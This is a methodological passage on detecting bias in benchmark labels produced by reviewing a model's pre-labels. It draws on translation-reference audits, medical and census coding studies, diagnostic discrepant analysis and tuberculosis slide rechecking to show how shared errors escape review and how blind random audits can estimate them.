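The strongest test starts with a random sample of, say, 200 published questions. People answer these without seeing the published answer or any model's answer. The team compares their answers with the published labels to find which labels are wrong, provided that someone checks the new answers for mistakes. The team then counts how many of the wrong labels match A's answer and how many match B's.

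This test works because wrong answers help identify their source. *Bias in the Loop* cites earlier research in which errors from pre-labelling were more systematic than those people made on their own. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that each model had its own pattern of wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. If the wrong labels match A's mistakes far more often than they match a similar model's, A is their likely source.

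In the invented benchmark, 200 questions would contain about 17 wrong labels. A gives the same wrong answer as the label on 12 of them, and B on 3.

| | B gives the same wrong answer | B gives another answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives the same wrong answer** | 3 | 9 |
| **A gives another answer** | 0 | 5 |

Only the nine cases in which exactly one model matches the label can distinguish the models. If the labels favoured neither model, each of these labels would be equally likely to match either one. The chance that all nine would match the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. This is an exact version of McNemar's test, which Berzak and colleagues used to compare their parsers' scores.

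The numbers would vary from sample to sample. If B never matches a wrong label that A doesn't, as in this example, the result is significant at the 5% level when A matches at least six wrong labels that B doesn't (*p* = 0.03). A sample of 200 questions has an 89% chance of containing six or more such labels, while a sample of 100 has a 30% chance.

The sample has to be random. If the team re-labels only the questions on which B and C reject the published answer, B disagrees with every label in the sample and so can't share any of the errors. A would then seem to have an advantage even if nobody had seen its answers.

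If the team stored the pre-labels, it should use them instead of running A again, because a newer version of A may give different answers. A newer version may also have learned the published answers, including the mistakes, from its training data, in which case it would match the benchmark because it had copied it. If the pre-labels are lost, the team needs a version of A from before the benchmark came out. It can run that version several times to see which answers are stable, much as Tieman and Markou collected five answers from each model to every question.

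An outsider who suspects pre-labelling but does not know which model the team used can run the same test on a list of candidates. The threshold needs to be stricter, because one of many models may stand out by chance. With 20 candidates, a common correction lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025. A result of ten cases to none would still meet that threshold, but nine to none would not.

### Choosing the comparison model

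B is a fair comparison because it is as accurate as A. A much more accurate model would share fewer wrong labels simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

A dataset can appear biased towards a model even if the labellers never saw its answers. Suppose people labelled the benchmark without suggestions and made 84 mistakes, mostly on hard questions. On these 84 questions, model A is wrong half the time, and a stronger model, D, is wrong one time in eight. When either model is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer as the people half the time. A would then share about 21 of the wrong labels and D about 5, which looks like strong evidence of bias towards A.

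The team should match the models by their accuracy on independent labels. Scores on the suspect benchmark are misleading because the bias being tested has already raised A's score. A model that scores the same as A on that benchmark, and disagrees with A as often as B does, would actually be right on about 91% of the questions. It would share few errors with A and make the bias look larger than it is. The 200 new labels can help with the matching, but they measure each model's accuracy only to within about 5 or 6 points. Results from a similar benchmark with independent labels would also help, as would using several comparison models with accuracies just above and below A's.

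Models closely related to A are poor comparisons because they share many of its mistakes, which can hide the bias. Even among unrelated models, a comparison between equally accurate ones may not be fair. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others, and that more accurate models may choose them more often. For example, dividing by the wrong year's revenue is a more natural mistake than reading a figure from the wrong page.

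Tieman and Markou's study suggests a way to allow for such tempting answers. They estimate how often two models should give the same wrong answer, using each model's error rate and how often the other models agree when they are wrong on the same question. A benchmark team can similarly check how many unrelated models give each wrong label. If eight out of ten also answer 16.7% to the revenue question, A's match is weak evidence that the label came from A. A is a much more likely source if none of them does.

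Counting only the wrong labels on which both models are also wrong reduces the effect of accuracy. In the example, this leaves about six wrong labels in the sample of 200. A matches all six and B matches three, so the models differ on only three (*p* = 0.25). This version needs a much larger sample.

### Questions with several defensible answers

A published label can differ from a new one without being wrong. On the hardest items in the benchmark of Philippov and colleagues, the three lexicographers had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the dictionary senses were so close that experts could reasonably choose different ones.

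Questions with two defensible answers can distort the shared-error test. Suppose the sample of 200 also contains ten of them. Reviewers left A's answer in place on all ten, while the people labelling from scratch chose the other answer. B gives A's answer on five. If the team counts these labels as wrong, the result changes from 9–0 to 14–0. A does gain from these questions, although its answers to them are defensible.

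Someone should therefore judge each disagreement without knowing which answer was published. The judge can find the published answer wrong, the new answer wrong, or both acceptable. Only definite errors should count in the main test, and the team can report A's advantage on the other questions separately. The judges need a rule for separating errors from acceptable answers before they start, because the workers in Ding and colleagues' study disagreed substantially about which links were "close enough".

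You can also group answers that people can't reliably tell apart. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, experts agreed more often and models scored higher with all four sets of broader senses. If A's advantage disappears after the merger, it probably came from a preference between similar answers, but if it remains, A's mistakes are a more likely cause.

### How translation researchers detect edited references

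Translators who produce references for benchmarks are usually asked to work from scratch. Most sentences have many good translations, so a reference that closely resembles one program's output may have come from that program, even if it contains no mistakes.

Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, commissioned professional translations of 3,001 sentences into 101 languages. They forbade translators to use online translation engines, but copying from them was still the most significant problem their automatic checks found. To detect it, they used spBLEU to compare each translation with the output of two engines. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text into small units so that it works across languages.

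A sentence counted as a likely copy of engine A if it met both of these conditions:

- its spBLEU similarity to A's output was above 50
- it was more than 20 points closer to A's output than to engine B's.

For example, a translation that scores 72 against A and 45 against B is suspicious, but one that scores 72 and 60 is not, because the sentence may have one natural translation that both engines produced. Engine B has the same role here as model B in the shared-error test. If only one engine supported the language, meeting the first condition was enough to make a translation suspicious.

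When more than 10% of the sentences in a set looked like copies, the agency had to translate the set again. Goyal and colleagues chose the values 50 and 20 based on the scores of translations in tens of languages. The rule can miss heavily edited copies, and a set with 9% copied sentences would still pass.

A case from the translation competition WMT20 shows how researchers can confirm such a suspicion. The organisers had told agencies not to edit machine translations and warned that they could detect it, but missed one case. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, noticed that the online system ONLINE-B matched the official Czech reference better than CUNI-DocTransformer, the system people had rated highest. They hired two professional translators to retranslate the whole test.

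| | BLEU, official reference | BLEU, first new reference | BLEU, second new reference | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 35.9 | 36.5 | 30.2 | 82.8 |
| ONLINE-B | 41.1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 70.5 |

ONLINE-B leads by 5 points on the official reference but trails by 4 to 5 points on the new ones. The official reference was also closer to ONLINE-B than to CUNI-DocTransformer in 104 of the 130 documents. As far as the researchers knew, CUNI-DocTransformer was not yet online when the agency did its work, so the translator could not have copied from it.

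Kloudová and colleagues then looked for mistakes that someone translating from scratch would be very unlikely to make. The source text mentioned a company called Endeavor, which both ONLINE-B and the official reference spelled "Endeavour". Another sentence described a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at a celebrity's mansion. ONLINE-B's wording could be read to mean that Taco Tuesday was a restaurant near the mansion, and the translator's edit, which added the word "in", made this misreading explicit. The agency later acknowledged that it had edited machine output.

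A good reference can still be biased. People rated the edited Czech reference significantly higher than every competing system. Neither this rating nor the reference's similarity to other human translations was a good guide to its origin. In 96 of the 130 documents, ONLINE-B's output was closer to the two new translations than the official reference was, perhaps because the translator had tried to hide the copying or had chosen less literal wording. The bias did not affect the official ranking of the systems, because the human judges compared each translation with the source text and did not see the reference.

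The WMT25 organisers scored the human references as if they were a competing system. Kocmi and colleagues report that the references were in the winning group for only six of 15 language pairs. Scoring references this way is a useful check on their quality, but, as the Czech case illustrates, it doesn't show whether a translator started from a program's output.

These methods carry over best to benchmarks with long or detailed answers, such as written explanations or object outlines. A label that closely matches A's explanation but matches B's much less can be suspicious even for one item. A short answer such as 16.7% contains too little information for that, so the team has to look for a pattern across many wrong labels.

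### What remains unknown without independent labels

The size of the bias can't be measured from the published labels, the models' answers and the edit log alone, because they don't show which answers are right. In the invented benchmark, A is right on 800 questions and the reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewers were perfect instead, and A were right on 836 questions and B on 764, every published label, model answer and edit could be the same, but A's lead of 7.2 points would be a real difference in ability.

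Checks that use no new labels therefore depend on assumptions from outside the dataset. The ranking comparison assumes that A and B are equally suited to both benchmarks. The panel of other models assumes that those models don't share A's mistakes. The comparison of reviewers assumes that their questions were equally hard, and even then, the strict reviewer's error rate remains unknown.

Borrowing an undercorrection rate from another study is risky because the results depend heavily on which rate a team chooses. *Bias in the Loop*, for example, reports rates of 18% and 69%. With an acceptance rate of 83.6% and an overcorrection rate of 3%, an undercorrection rate of 18% would mean that A is right on 83% of the questions and that reviewers approved about 31 errors. A rate of 69% would mean that A is right on only 52% and that reviewers approved about 330 errors.

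The bias from showing annotators a proposed label differs between datasets, even when the task is similar. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared labels from people who saw a proposed category for the object in an image with a small set of labels from people who did not. The proposals clearly influenced people's choices in Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, but the effect was weak or absent in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. The paper attributes the variation to how ambiguous the images are and how easy the categories are to tell apart. A team that used an estimate from the street scenes for the kitchen objects would have underestimated the bias.

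Independent labels solve most of this problem, but they don't reveal how A's mistakes got into the benchmark. Reviewers may have approved them, annotators who were supposed to work alone may have secretly used A, or the people who wrote the labelling guidelines may have adopted one of A's conventions. A's advantage in the scores is the same in each case, but the remedy differs. Stored pre-labels and edit logs can help identify the cause, because they show whether a wrong answer was already on the screen when the reviewer approved it.

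## Why the usual quality checks can miss the same errors

Benchmark teams usually use several checks, such as measuring how often reviewers agree, adding a second reviewer, sending conflicts to an adjudicator, taking a majority vote or having another model look for mistakes. Most of these checks work by finding disagreement. A wrong pre-label may not cause any disagreement, because everyone who checks it sees the same plausible answer.

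The best measurements of how much such checks miss come from government statistics. Statistical offices employ coders to turn written answers into numeric codes for occupations, industries or diseases, and other people verify the codes. The first label comes from a person instead of a model, but a verifier who sees it is in the same position as a reviewer who sees a pre-label. Errors in single labels also matter less to a statistical office. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, points out that they tend to cancel out in totals, as when one nurse is coded as a doctor and one doctor as a nurse. Wrong reference answers to different questions in a benchmark don't cancel out in this way.

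### Agreement between reviewers who saw the same answer

Suppose two reviewers separately check all of model A's answers. Each changes 3% of the correct answers, and whenever they change a wrong answer, they replace it with the correct one. The table shows how often the two reviewers agree, assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

| Wrong pre-labels each reviewer approves | Agreement between the reviewers | Wrong pre-labels both approve |
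|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0 |
| 30% | 87% | 18 |
| 60% | 86% | 72 |
| 100% | 95% | 200 |

Reviewers who catch every mistake agree with each other exactly as often as reviewers who catch none. If two people answer from scratch, each get 90% of the questions right and make unrelated mistakes, they would agree on only about 81%, even though their answers are better than A's. Cohen's kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects only for agreement by chance.

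High agreement between annotators is evidence of accuracy only if they worked without seeing the pre-label. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, workers chose the same labels far more often once they saw GPT-4's suggestions, so a paper that reported only their assisted agreement would make the task seem easier than it is. Low agreement is still a useful warning that the instructions are unclear or the task is hard.

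### What a second reviewer misses

A second reviewer gets a harder set of errors than the first, because the first has already removed most of the obvious ones. Suppose A's 200 errors are 160 slips, of which reviewers miss about 20%, and 40 breaches of the annotation rules, of which they miss 69%. The first review catches 70% of the errors, leaving 32 slips and 28 breaches. A second reviewer with the same abilities would leave 6 slips and 19 breaches, a total of 25 errors. If the second reviewer also caught 70%, 18 would remain.

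Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, measured how well several kinds of check worked on US death certificates. Coders at the National Center for Health Statistics gave each medical condition on a certificate a number from a standard classification of diseases. The study used six codings of each of 8,973 certificates from 1974 data. The original coder and two colleagues had already coded each certificate independently as part of the office's routine. For the study, a verifier then looked at the original coder's codes and checked them, one expert coded the certificates with two of the earlier codings in view, and another expert coded them without seeing any.

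The best estimate of the original coders' error rate is 4.27%, or 1,180 errors. It is based on the second expert's codes, corrected for that expert's own mistakes. Every other method gave a lower estimate.

| Method | Error rate it reported |
|---|---|
| Expert who saw no earlier codes (best estimate) | 4.27% |
| Three independent coders, with the majority code taken as right | 3.75% |
| Verifier who saw the original codes | 3.67% |
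| Two independent coders, with an expert deciding where they differed | 3.05% |

The verifiers made two kinds of mistake that nearly cancelled out in their total, which makes them seem almost as accurate as three independent coders. They found 811 of the 1,180 errors and missed 369, an undercorrection rate of 31%. They also marked 357 right codes as wrong, so their original count gave an error rate of 4.24%, almost the same as the best estimate. (The lower figure of 3.67% allows for ambiguous cases in which verifiers could normally change a code without counting it as the coder's error.) If the office had adopted all of the verifiers' changes, and they had supplied the right code for each error they found, 726 wrong codes would have remained, a reduction of only 38% even though the verifiers found 69% of the errors.

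These verifiers also worked under unusually good conditions. They were among the most accurate coders in the unit, had no production targets and knew that others would study their work. In 1973, when the office had last used dependent verification, verifiers knew that almost nobody would review their decisions. The office paid cash awards for high output, and verifiers had to retype only the records they changed, so approving a record was faster than correcting it. The measured error rate rose from 2.5% that year to 3.2% in 1974, after the office switched to independent coding with almost the same staff and instructions. Harris and French treat the rise as evidence that the earlier check had missed errors. They also cite studies in which dependent verifiers missed 30% to 70% of errors, depending on the difficulty of the coding.

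Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that verification removes 50% of errors. In its 1965 census, verification removed 10 of 19 errors in a sample of codes for people's relationship to the head of the household, which are easy to assign. On codes for industry, which are harder, it removed only 27 of 80. Lyberg warns that these figures probably make verification look somewhat worse than it was, because the researchers treated the majority view of three skilled coders as the truth, and some of the supposed errors matched the outvoted coder's choice. The contrast between easy and hard codes still resembles the one between slips and rule errors in *Bias in the Loop*.

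If reviewers remove about half of the errors regardless of who they are, the most accurate people should write the first labels. Lyberg compares coders who are wrong 10% of the time with coders who are wrong 20%. When the weaker group codes and the stronger group verifies, 10% of the final codes are wrong, but when they swap roles, only 5% are. According to Lyberg, managers resisted having the stronger group code first. Pre-labelling often has the same drawback as having the weaker group code first, because a model supplies the first label even where its reviewers would have been more accurate.

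Missed errors also weaken spot checks. In *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, Harris describes an inspector who samples 90 codes from a batch and accepts it if no more than seven are wrong. A batch with 14% errors passes about 5% of the time if the inspector finds every error in the sample, but 71% of the time if the inspector misses half of them. The problem was already familiar, and Harris's references include a 1969 paper by George Minton on inspection and correction errors in data processing. A benchmark team has the same problem when it samples 90 labels and shows each one to an expert next to its question.

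People miss errors even when checking requires no judgement. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (2011), Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues planted errors in 680 typed values and had 38 students check them against paper forms. Students who compared the two by eye left an average of 12.4 errors, while those who retyped everything and let a computer flag the differences left 0.5. A third group, who looked at the typed values while someone read the paper forms aloud, left 1.1. These students could also see the existing entries, so attending to every value may matter as well as working independently. But this group had only seven students, and the difference from checking by eye was not statistically significant.

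### Adjudicating only the disagreements

Many teams have two people label or review each item and send only the conflicts to an expert. This method found the fewest errors in the mortality study. The original coder and a colleague differed on 2,055 of 27,952 codes. The expert attributed 852 errors to the original coder in those conflicts, an error rate of 3.05% across all codes.

The expert had coded every certificate, including those on which the two coders agreed. Across all certificates, the error rate was 3.60% after correction for the expert's own mistakes. At least 140 errors were therefore in codes that an adjudicator would never have checked, because both coders had given the same wrong code.

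The remaining gap, between 3.60% and 4.27%, probably comes from whether the experts saw the earlier codings. The same six experts took turns in both roles, and they found fewer errors when they could see two earlier codings than when they coded alone. Some of this leniency may be justified, since a colleague's code can draw attention to a reasonable alternative. Where experts listed more than one acceptable coding, those who had seen the two coders' work accepted both of their conflicting codes 61% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had not.

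The two coders in this study worked independently, so an error missed adjudication only if both of them made it. When both reviewers have seen A's answer, an error in it misses adjudication if neither of them objects. With the mix of slips and rule errors above, about 25 of A's mistakes would never reach the adjudicator, yet the team could truthfully report that an expert had resolved every disagreement.

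### When the majority is wrong

Three independent coders came closer to the best estimate, but their majority code was also sometimes wrong. Two coders outvoted a third on about 9% of the codes in the mortality study. In those cases, the expert accepted the majority code about 80% of the time and the outvoted code 23% of the time, including about 6% of cases where the expert accepted both. On certificates that at least one expert thought could be coded in several ways, the expert accepted the outvoted code 41% of the time.

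The majority vote underestimates the error rate partly because, when the outvoted coder is right, the system records one error instead of two. Staff at the National Center for Health Statistics also worried that careless coders would outvote good ones. Harris and French found some support for this: a good coder outvoted by one good and one poor coder was right in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for a poor coder outvoted by two good ones.

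Lyberg describes how two careless coders can win a majority vote. The instructions assign code 111 to one diagnosis, but a later instruction changes it to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop after the first instruction outvote the one who has read both. Similarly, two annotators who know that growth is a percentage of revenue, but haven't checked which year's revenue, could outvote a colleague who correctly answers 20%.

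Adding voters helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. The table applies this to A's 200 errors. Each reviewer sees A's answer, votes separately, and misses 20% of slips and 69% of rule errors.

| Reviewers voting | Slips approved (of 160) | Rule errors approved (of 40) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | 17 | 31 | 48 |
| 5 | 9 | 33 | 42 |

Voting removes most slips but makes the result worse on rule errors, because most reviewers get those wrong. Five reviewers cost five times as much as one and still approve 42 of A's mistakes. Two reviewers in sequence would leave about 25 if the team accepted every correction either made, but they would also overturn more right answers.

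Voting works much better when people label independently. Harris reports that when three coders independently chose the same code, it was correct 98.5% of the time, and that figure may be too low because it counts some of the expert's mistakes against the coders. Lyberg cites tests on occupation codes in which 0.7% to 1.8% of the codes that coders agreed on were wrong. A third vote can't correct these few errors when the first two coders agree, so some censuses brought in a third coder only when the first two differed.

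### Experts who disagree with themselves

All of these comparisons depend on an expert's judgement, which may also be wrong. The two experts in the mortality study disagreed on 2.2% of the codes, about half the error rate they were trying to measure. For 684 of the certificates, at least one expert thought more than one coding was acceptable, but both thought so for only 114.

Even the best estimate of the error rate, 4.27%, depends partly on majority agreement among coders. The independent expert originally put the coders' error rate at 5.37%. Harris and French then removed 303 of the errors the expert had marked, because they treated the expert as wrong if at least three of the other four coders they compared agreed on a different code. Most of these were probably the expert's mistakes. But the same rule would also remove any error that most coders made and only the expert avoided, so the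 true rate may have been higher than 4.27%.

Experts can also give different answers when they repeat the same work. Statistics Sweden had coders code the same material twice, some weeks apart, and Lyberg mentions cases in which a coder changed more than 10% of their codes the second time. In the 1970 census, the office repeated the test with five of the experts who supplied the "true" codes for its evaluation, and Lyberg calls their inconsistency disturbing. An adjudicator who would answer 5% of the questions differently next month can't settle whether a benchmark has 2% or 4% wrong reference answers. Some of these changes will be slips that careful rechecking can correct, but others come from questions that don't have a single right answer.

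### Models as checkers

An easy way to check a benchmark is to have a model answer every question and flag the labels that differ from its answers. This misses a wrong label when the checking model makes the same mistake as the pre-labelling model. In the invented benchmark, A would flag none of the 60 approved errors, because it made them. A closely related model that repeats three quarters of A's mistakes would flag about 15, and B would flag 45.

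B is a good checker compared with the other methods. It would flag 236 labels, of which 69 are wrong, including all 24 cases where reviewers had overturned a right answer. People would still need to decide each flagged case, because the other 167 labels are correct. If the team automatically replaced the flagged labels with B's answers, it would introduce far more errors than it removed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that a checker from a different company can still make the same mistakes. Asking the checker whether the published answer is correct has a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues found that models judge answers more favourably when the answers come from similar models.

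When several models decide which annotations people see, errors the models share can go unnoticed, just as shared errors can in adjudication. People never inspected 268,620 of the annotations for *iWorld-Bench*. If 1% of those were wrong, there would be about 2,700 errors, compared with the roughly 4,000 annotations that the whole process changed. The actual rate could be much lower, but we can't determine it from the models' agreement.

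### Re-examining only the surprising labels

When a strong model fails a question, a developer may suspect the reference answer and ask an expert to recheck it. Each correction makes the benchmark more accurate, but together they can make a comparison between models less fair. The table shows what happens in the invented benchmark if the experts always find the right answer.

| Labels re-examined | Number of labels | Wrong labels left | A's score | B's score |
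|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84 | 83.6% | 76.4% |
| Those that A disputes | 164 | 60 | 86.0% | 78.5% |
| Those that A or B disputes | 306 | 15 | 81.5% | 81.5% |

Re-examining the labels that A disputes restores the 24 right answers that reviewers had overturned, but leaves in place all 60 errors they had approved. The share of wrong labels falls from 8.4% to 6.0%, but A's score moves further from its true accuracy of 80%, and its lead over B grows from 7.2 to 7.5 points.

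Adding B's disputes removes 45 of the approved errors and gives the two models equal scores. Both models make the remaining 15 errors, so both still score above their true accuracy. An equally accurate third model that gets half of those 15 questions right and repeats A's answer on a quarter of them would score about 2 points lower.

People may also look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants read about six trials in which teaching suited to pupils' level had improved learning, then analysed data from an invented trial of the same kind. The data used 99 for missing test scores, and anyone who overlooked this got a wrong result. For half of the applicants, the first wrong result showed that the programme had helped, as they expected, and for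 the others it showed harm.

Only 7.8% of applicants noticed the problem when the result looked as expected. An unexpected result raised this by about 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 18%. The evidence is weak, because the estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051) and relies partly on a comparison that the researchers added after the experiment. The comparison they had planned showed an increase of 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. More than 90% of applicants missed the mistake on the first question whether or not the result was surprising, so a surprising result does not reliably lead people to notice errors.

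Medical researchers have studied the same bias in a procedure called discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. To evaluate a new test for an infection, a laboratory compares it with an established test that also makes mistakes. It then retests only the samples on which the two disagree and corrects the established test's results accordingly. *Some Issues in Resolution* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) describes this as the traditional way of dealing with an imperfect standard. In a benchmark, A corresponds to the new test, and the published labels correspond to the established test's results.

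The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on diagnostic tests advises against correcting results by rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree. This assumes that both tests are right whenever they agree, which nobody has checked. The guidance also warns against judging a new test by a procedure that uses the new test's own result, because the procedure will tend to favour the new test. Pre-labelling does this when reviewers build the reference answer from the answer of a model that the benchmark will score.

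*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review from 2019, also reports that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* cites it as an example of the bias that arises when researchers establish the truth for only some samples. But the practice has persisted. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* (2017) reviewed ten studies of tests for gut infections, four of which had rechecked disputed results with further tests that were not sufficiently independent of those being compared.

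A recent example is *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026), which compares two tests for respiratory viruses. For four of the viruses, the researchers ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed, and took the majority result as the new standard. Where the first two agreed, they already formed a majority, so any mistake they shared became part of the standard. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) avoids this. Its researchers investigated the disagreements and reported what they found, but did not use it to recalculate the test's performance.

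According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate requires a reliable reference method and a recheck of at least some of the cases in which the two tests agree. In the invented benchmark, the cases of agreement are the 836 labels that match A's answers. About 7% of them are wrong, compared with 15% of the 164 labels that differ from A's answers. A team with time for only 100 checks would find about twice as many errors by checking only labels that differ, but it would miss every error that favours A, because those errors are all among the labels that match.

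## Auditing the reviewers

In the invented benchmark, model A and its reviewers agree on 836 answers, and 60 of these are wrong. To find such errors, an auditor has to check a random sample of all the answers without seeing A's labels. The auditor will make mistakes too, so a good audit also measures the auditor's accuracy.

### How tuberculosis laboratories check their readers

Many laboratories diagnose tuberculosis by staining a patient's sputum on a glass slide (a smear) and looking for the bacteria under a microscope. The technician can overlook a few bacteria or mistake something else for them. Nsawotebba, Ibanda and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program*, describe a national scheme in Uganda that checked about 1,400 laboratories in 2017. It works as follows:

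1. Every quarter, a supervisor draws ten slides from each laboratory's register, at fixed intervals from a random starting point.
2. A first controller gets the slides and their numbers, but not the laboratory's results, and reads them again.
3. A second controller rereads every slide on which the laboratory and the first controller disagree. This third reading counts as the truth.
4. The second controller records whether the laboratory or the first controller made the error.

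The scheme therefore checks the first controller as well as the laboratory. It replaced guidelines under which a single controller reread all positive slides and 10% of negative ones.

Random selection and blinding can change an audit's result a great deal. According to the WHO, laboratories in two Mexican states appeared to have found 99.7% and 98.9% of the positive smears in 1998, when controllers could see the earlier results and the slides were not a random sample. In 2002, with random samples and blinded controllers, the figures were 86.7% and 84.7%. Some of the drop could be a real decline in the laboratories' performance over the four years, and the figures can't separate the effect of blinding from that of random selection.

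In Uganda, the false-negative rate in the 660 laboratories that took part throughout fell from 2.9% in 2008 to 0.7% in 2017. The laboratories probably improved, but there was no comparison group. Less careful first controllers could also have caused some of the fall, because nobody rereads a slide when the laboratory and the first controller agree. Suppose a laboratory reads 20 faint positive smears, and every reader misses half of the faint smears they read. The laboratory misses ten, the first controller misses five of those ten, and the scheme records only five errors.

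The second controller in Uganda receives both earlier results with the slides, so this reading isn't blind. A benchmark team can improve on this process by hiding the earlier answers from everyone and rechecking some of the answers people agree on.

In Ethiopia, controllers must reach 95% agreement for at least two quarters before they start rechecking slides, according to *Decentralization of Acid Fast Bacilli(AFB) External Quality Assurance Using Blind Rechecking*. A quality officer compares the readings, and a third expert reads the slide if the first two controllers differ.

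The evidence can also change before the check. *Systematic restaining of sputum smears for quality control is useful in Burundi* (Buzingo, Sanders and colleagues, 2003) compared rechecking before and after the slides were restained. Before restaining, controllers disputed 59 of 189 positive results (31%) but 10 of 825 negative ones (1%). Stains can fade, so a correct positive may later look like a mistake. A benchmark has the same problem if its questions refer to web pages or live databases, so the team should keep copies of what the annotators saw.

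### Defining an error

An auditor needs a written rule for what counts as wrong before seeing any disagreements. For the revenue question, the rule might be that growth is measured relative to the earlier year and that answers may differ by rounding.

The definition of a wrong label can matter as much as the care of the people who apply it. Guo used a figure of 11.1% for wrong labels in ImageNet, which comes from one set of new labels; the figure from a second set is 15.7%. The two sets agree for only 86% of the images on whether the original label is right. For the first set, people marked every noticeable object from scratch, while for the second they accepted or rejected categories that models had proposed.

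Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found that unclear definitions had caused errors in their own audit. CyberGym is a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce known security flaws in software. A language model labelled each of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks twice, judging whether the description, the repair and the program versions all concerned the same flaw. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers then judged 90 of these without seeing the model's labels, and 2 of the 90 labels were wrong. In one case, the model had relied on an incomplete repair, although the program supplied with the task already contained a later one. In the other, it had applied the description to a function the description did not cover.

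The rule should also cover cases where the auditor can't decide. Guo's annotator checked 200 images from ImageNet-A, a set of images that are hard for models, and marked 60 as unclear. Of the other 140, 10% had a wrong label. The error rate for all 200 would be 7% if every unclear label were right and 37% if every one were wrong. An auditor should report this range or get a second opinion on the unclear items, because leaving them out means assuming they have the same error rate as the rest.

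### Drawing the sample

The sample has to include both answers that reviewers approved and answers they changed. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. An automatic check found that 23.8% of the flagged labels it examined were wrong. The paper notes that this is not the benchmarks' error rate, because the questions were not a random sample.

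A team can still divide the benchmark into groups and sample from each at random, as long as it weights the results by group size. In the blind review of CyberGym labels, both errors were in a group that Ding and Wu had deliberately oversampled. The unweighted error rate of 2 in 90 would imply about 31 wrong labels among the 1,400, but the weighted estimate is 12.

If a team has no reason to focus on a particular group of items, it should sample from each group in proportion to its size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by how confident the model said it was. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimate of the model's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when the checks were split equally among the groups and 2.5 points when they were split in proportion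 to group size. Proportional sampling did not require the model's stated confidence to be accurate.

For the invented benchmark, a proportional sample of 300 questions would contain about 250 with approved answers and 50 with changed ones. Answering them all from scratch, at six minutes each, would take 30 hours, more than half of the 50 hours that pre-labelling saved.

### Relabelling and settling the differences

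The auditor answers each sampled question from the original accounts, without seeing A's answer, the published answer or the reviewer's name. Checking the published answers instead would be faster, but the verifiers in the mortality-coding study missed 31% of the errors when they worked that way.

Another person then settles the differences, also without knowing which answer was published. The two answers should appear in random order and in the same format, because a unit or a typical phrase can reveal which one came from a model. For the revenue question, that person would choose between "16.7%" and "20%", with no working shown.

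The person who settles disagreements over labels should not have a stake in the result. In the CyberGym review, Ding and Wu confirmed the final decisions on labels from their own audit. Nothing suggests that they decided wrongly, but the small number of corrections would have been more convincing if an outsider had confirmed the decisions.

Some of the questions on which the auditor agrees with the published answer should go through the same process. The team can pair the agreed answer with a different one from another model, so that they look like the other questions. If the person settling them prefers the other answer and a closer look confirms that choice, the auditor and the reviewers have made the same mistake. This would reveal some of the errors that the Ugandan scheme can't detect.

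### Estimating the two error rates

Suppose the auditor finds that 18 of the 250 answers the reviewers approved are wrong, as are 7 of the 50 they changed. In those 7 cases, the reviewers replaced a correct answer from A with a wrong one, and in the other 43 they corrected A's mistake.

| What reviewers did | Answers in the benchmark | Answers checked | Wrong answers found | Estimated wrong answers in the benchmark |
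|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved A's answer | 836 | 250 | 18 | 60 |
| Changed A's answer | 164 | 50 | 7 | 23 |

The changed group therefore contains about 141 of A's wrong answers (43/50 of 164). Adding the 60 that reviewers approved gives a total of about 201 wrong answers, so the undercorrection rate is 60/201, or 30%. The overcorrection rate is 23 out of the 799 answers that A got right, or 3%. The undercorrection estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 22% and 38%.

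A reviewer overcorrects by changing a correct pre-label to a wrong answer. If the pre-label was wrong and the reviewer changed it to another wrong answer, the reviewer noticed the error but replaced it with a new one. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to compare the right answer with both the pre-label and the published answer.

The two rates are more informative than the share of decisions that reviewers get right. In the invented benchmark, reviewers get 91.6% of decisions right even though they miss 30% of the errors, and approving everything would score 80%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues found a real case of this when they had models judge each other's answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have done almost as well.

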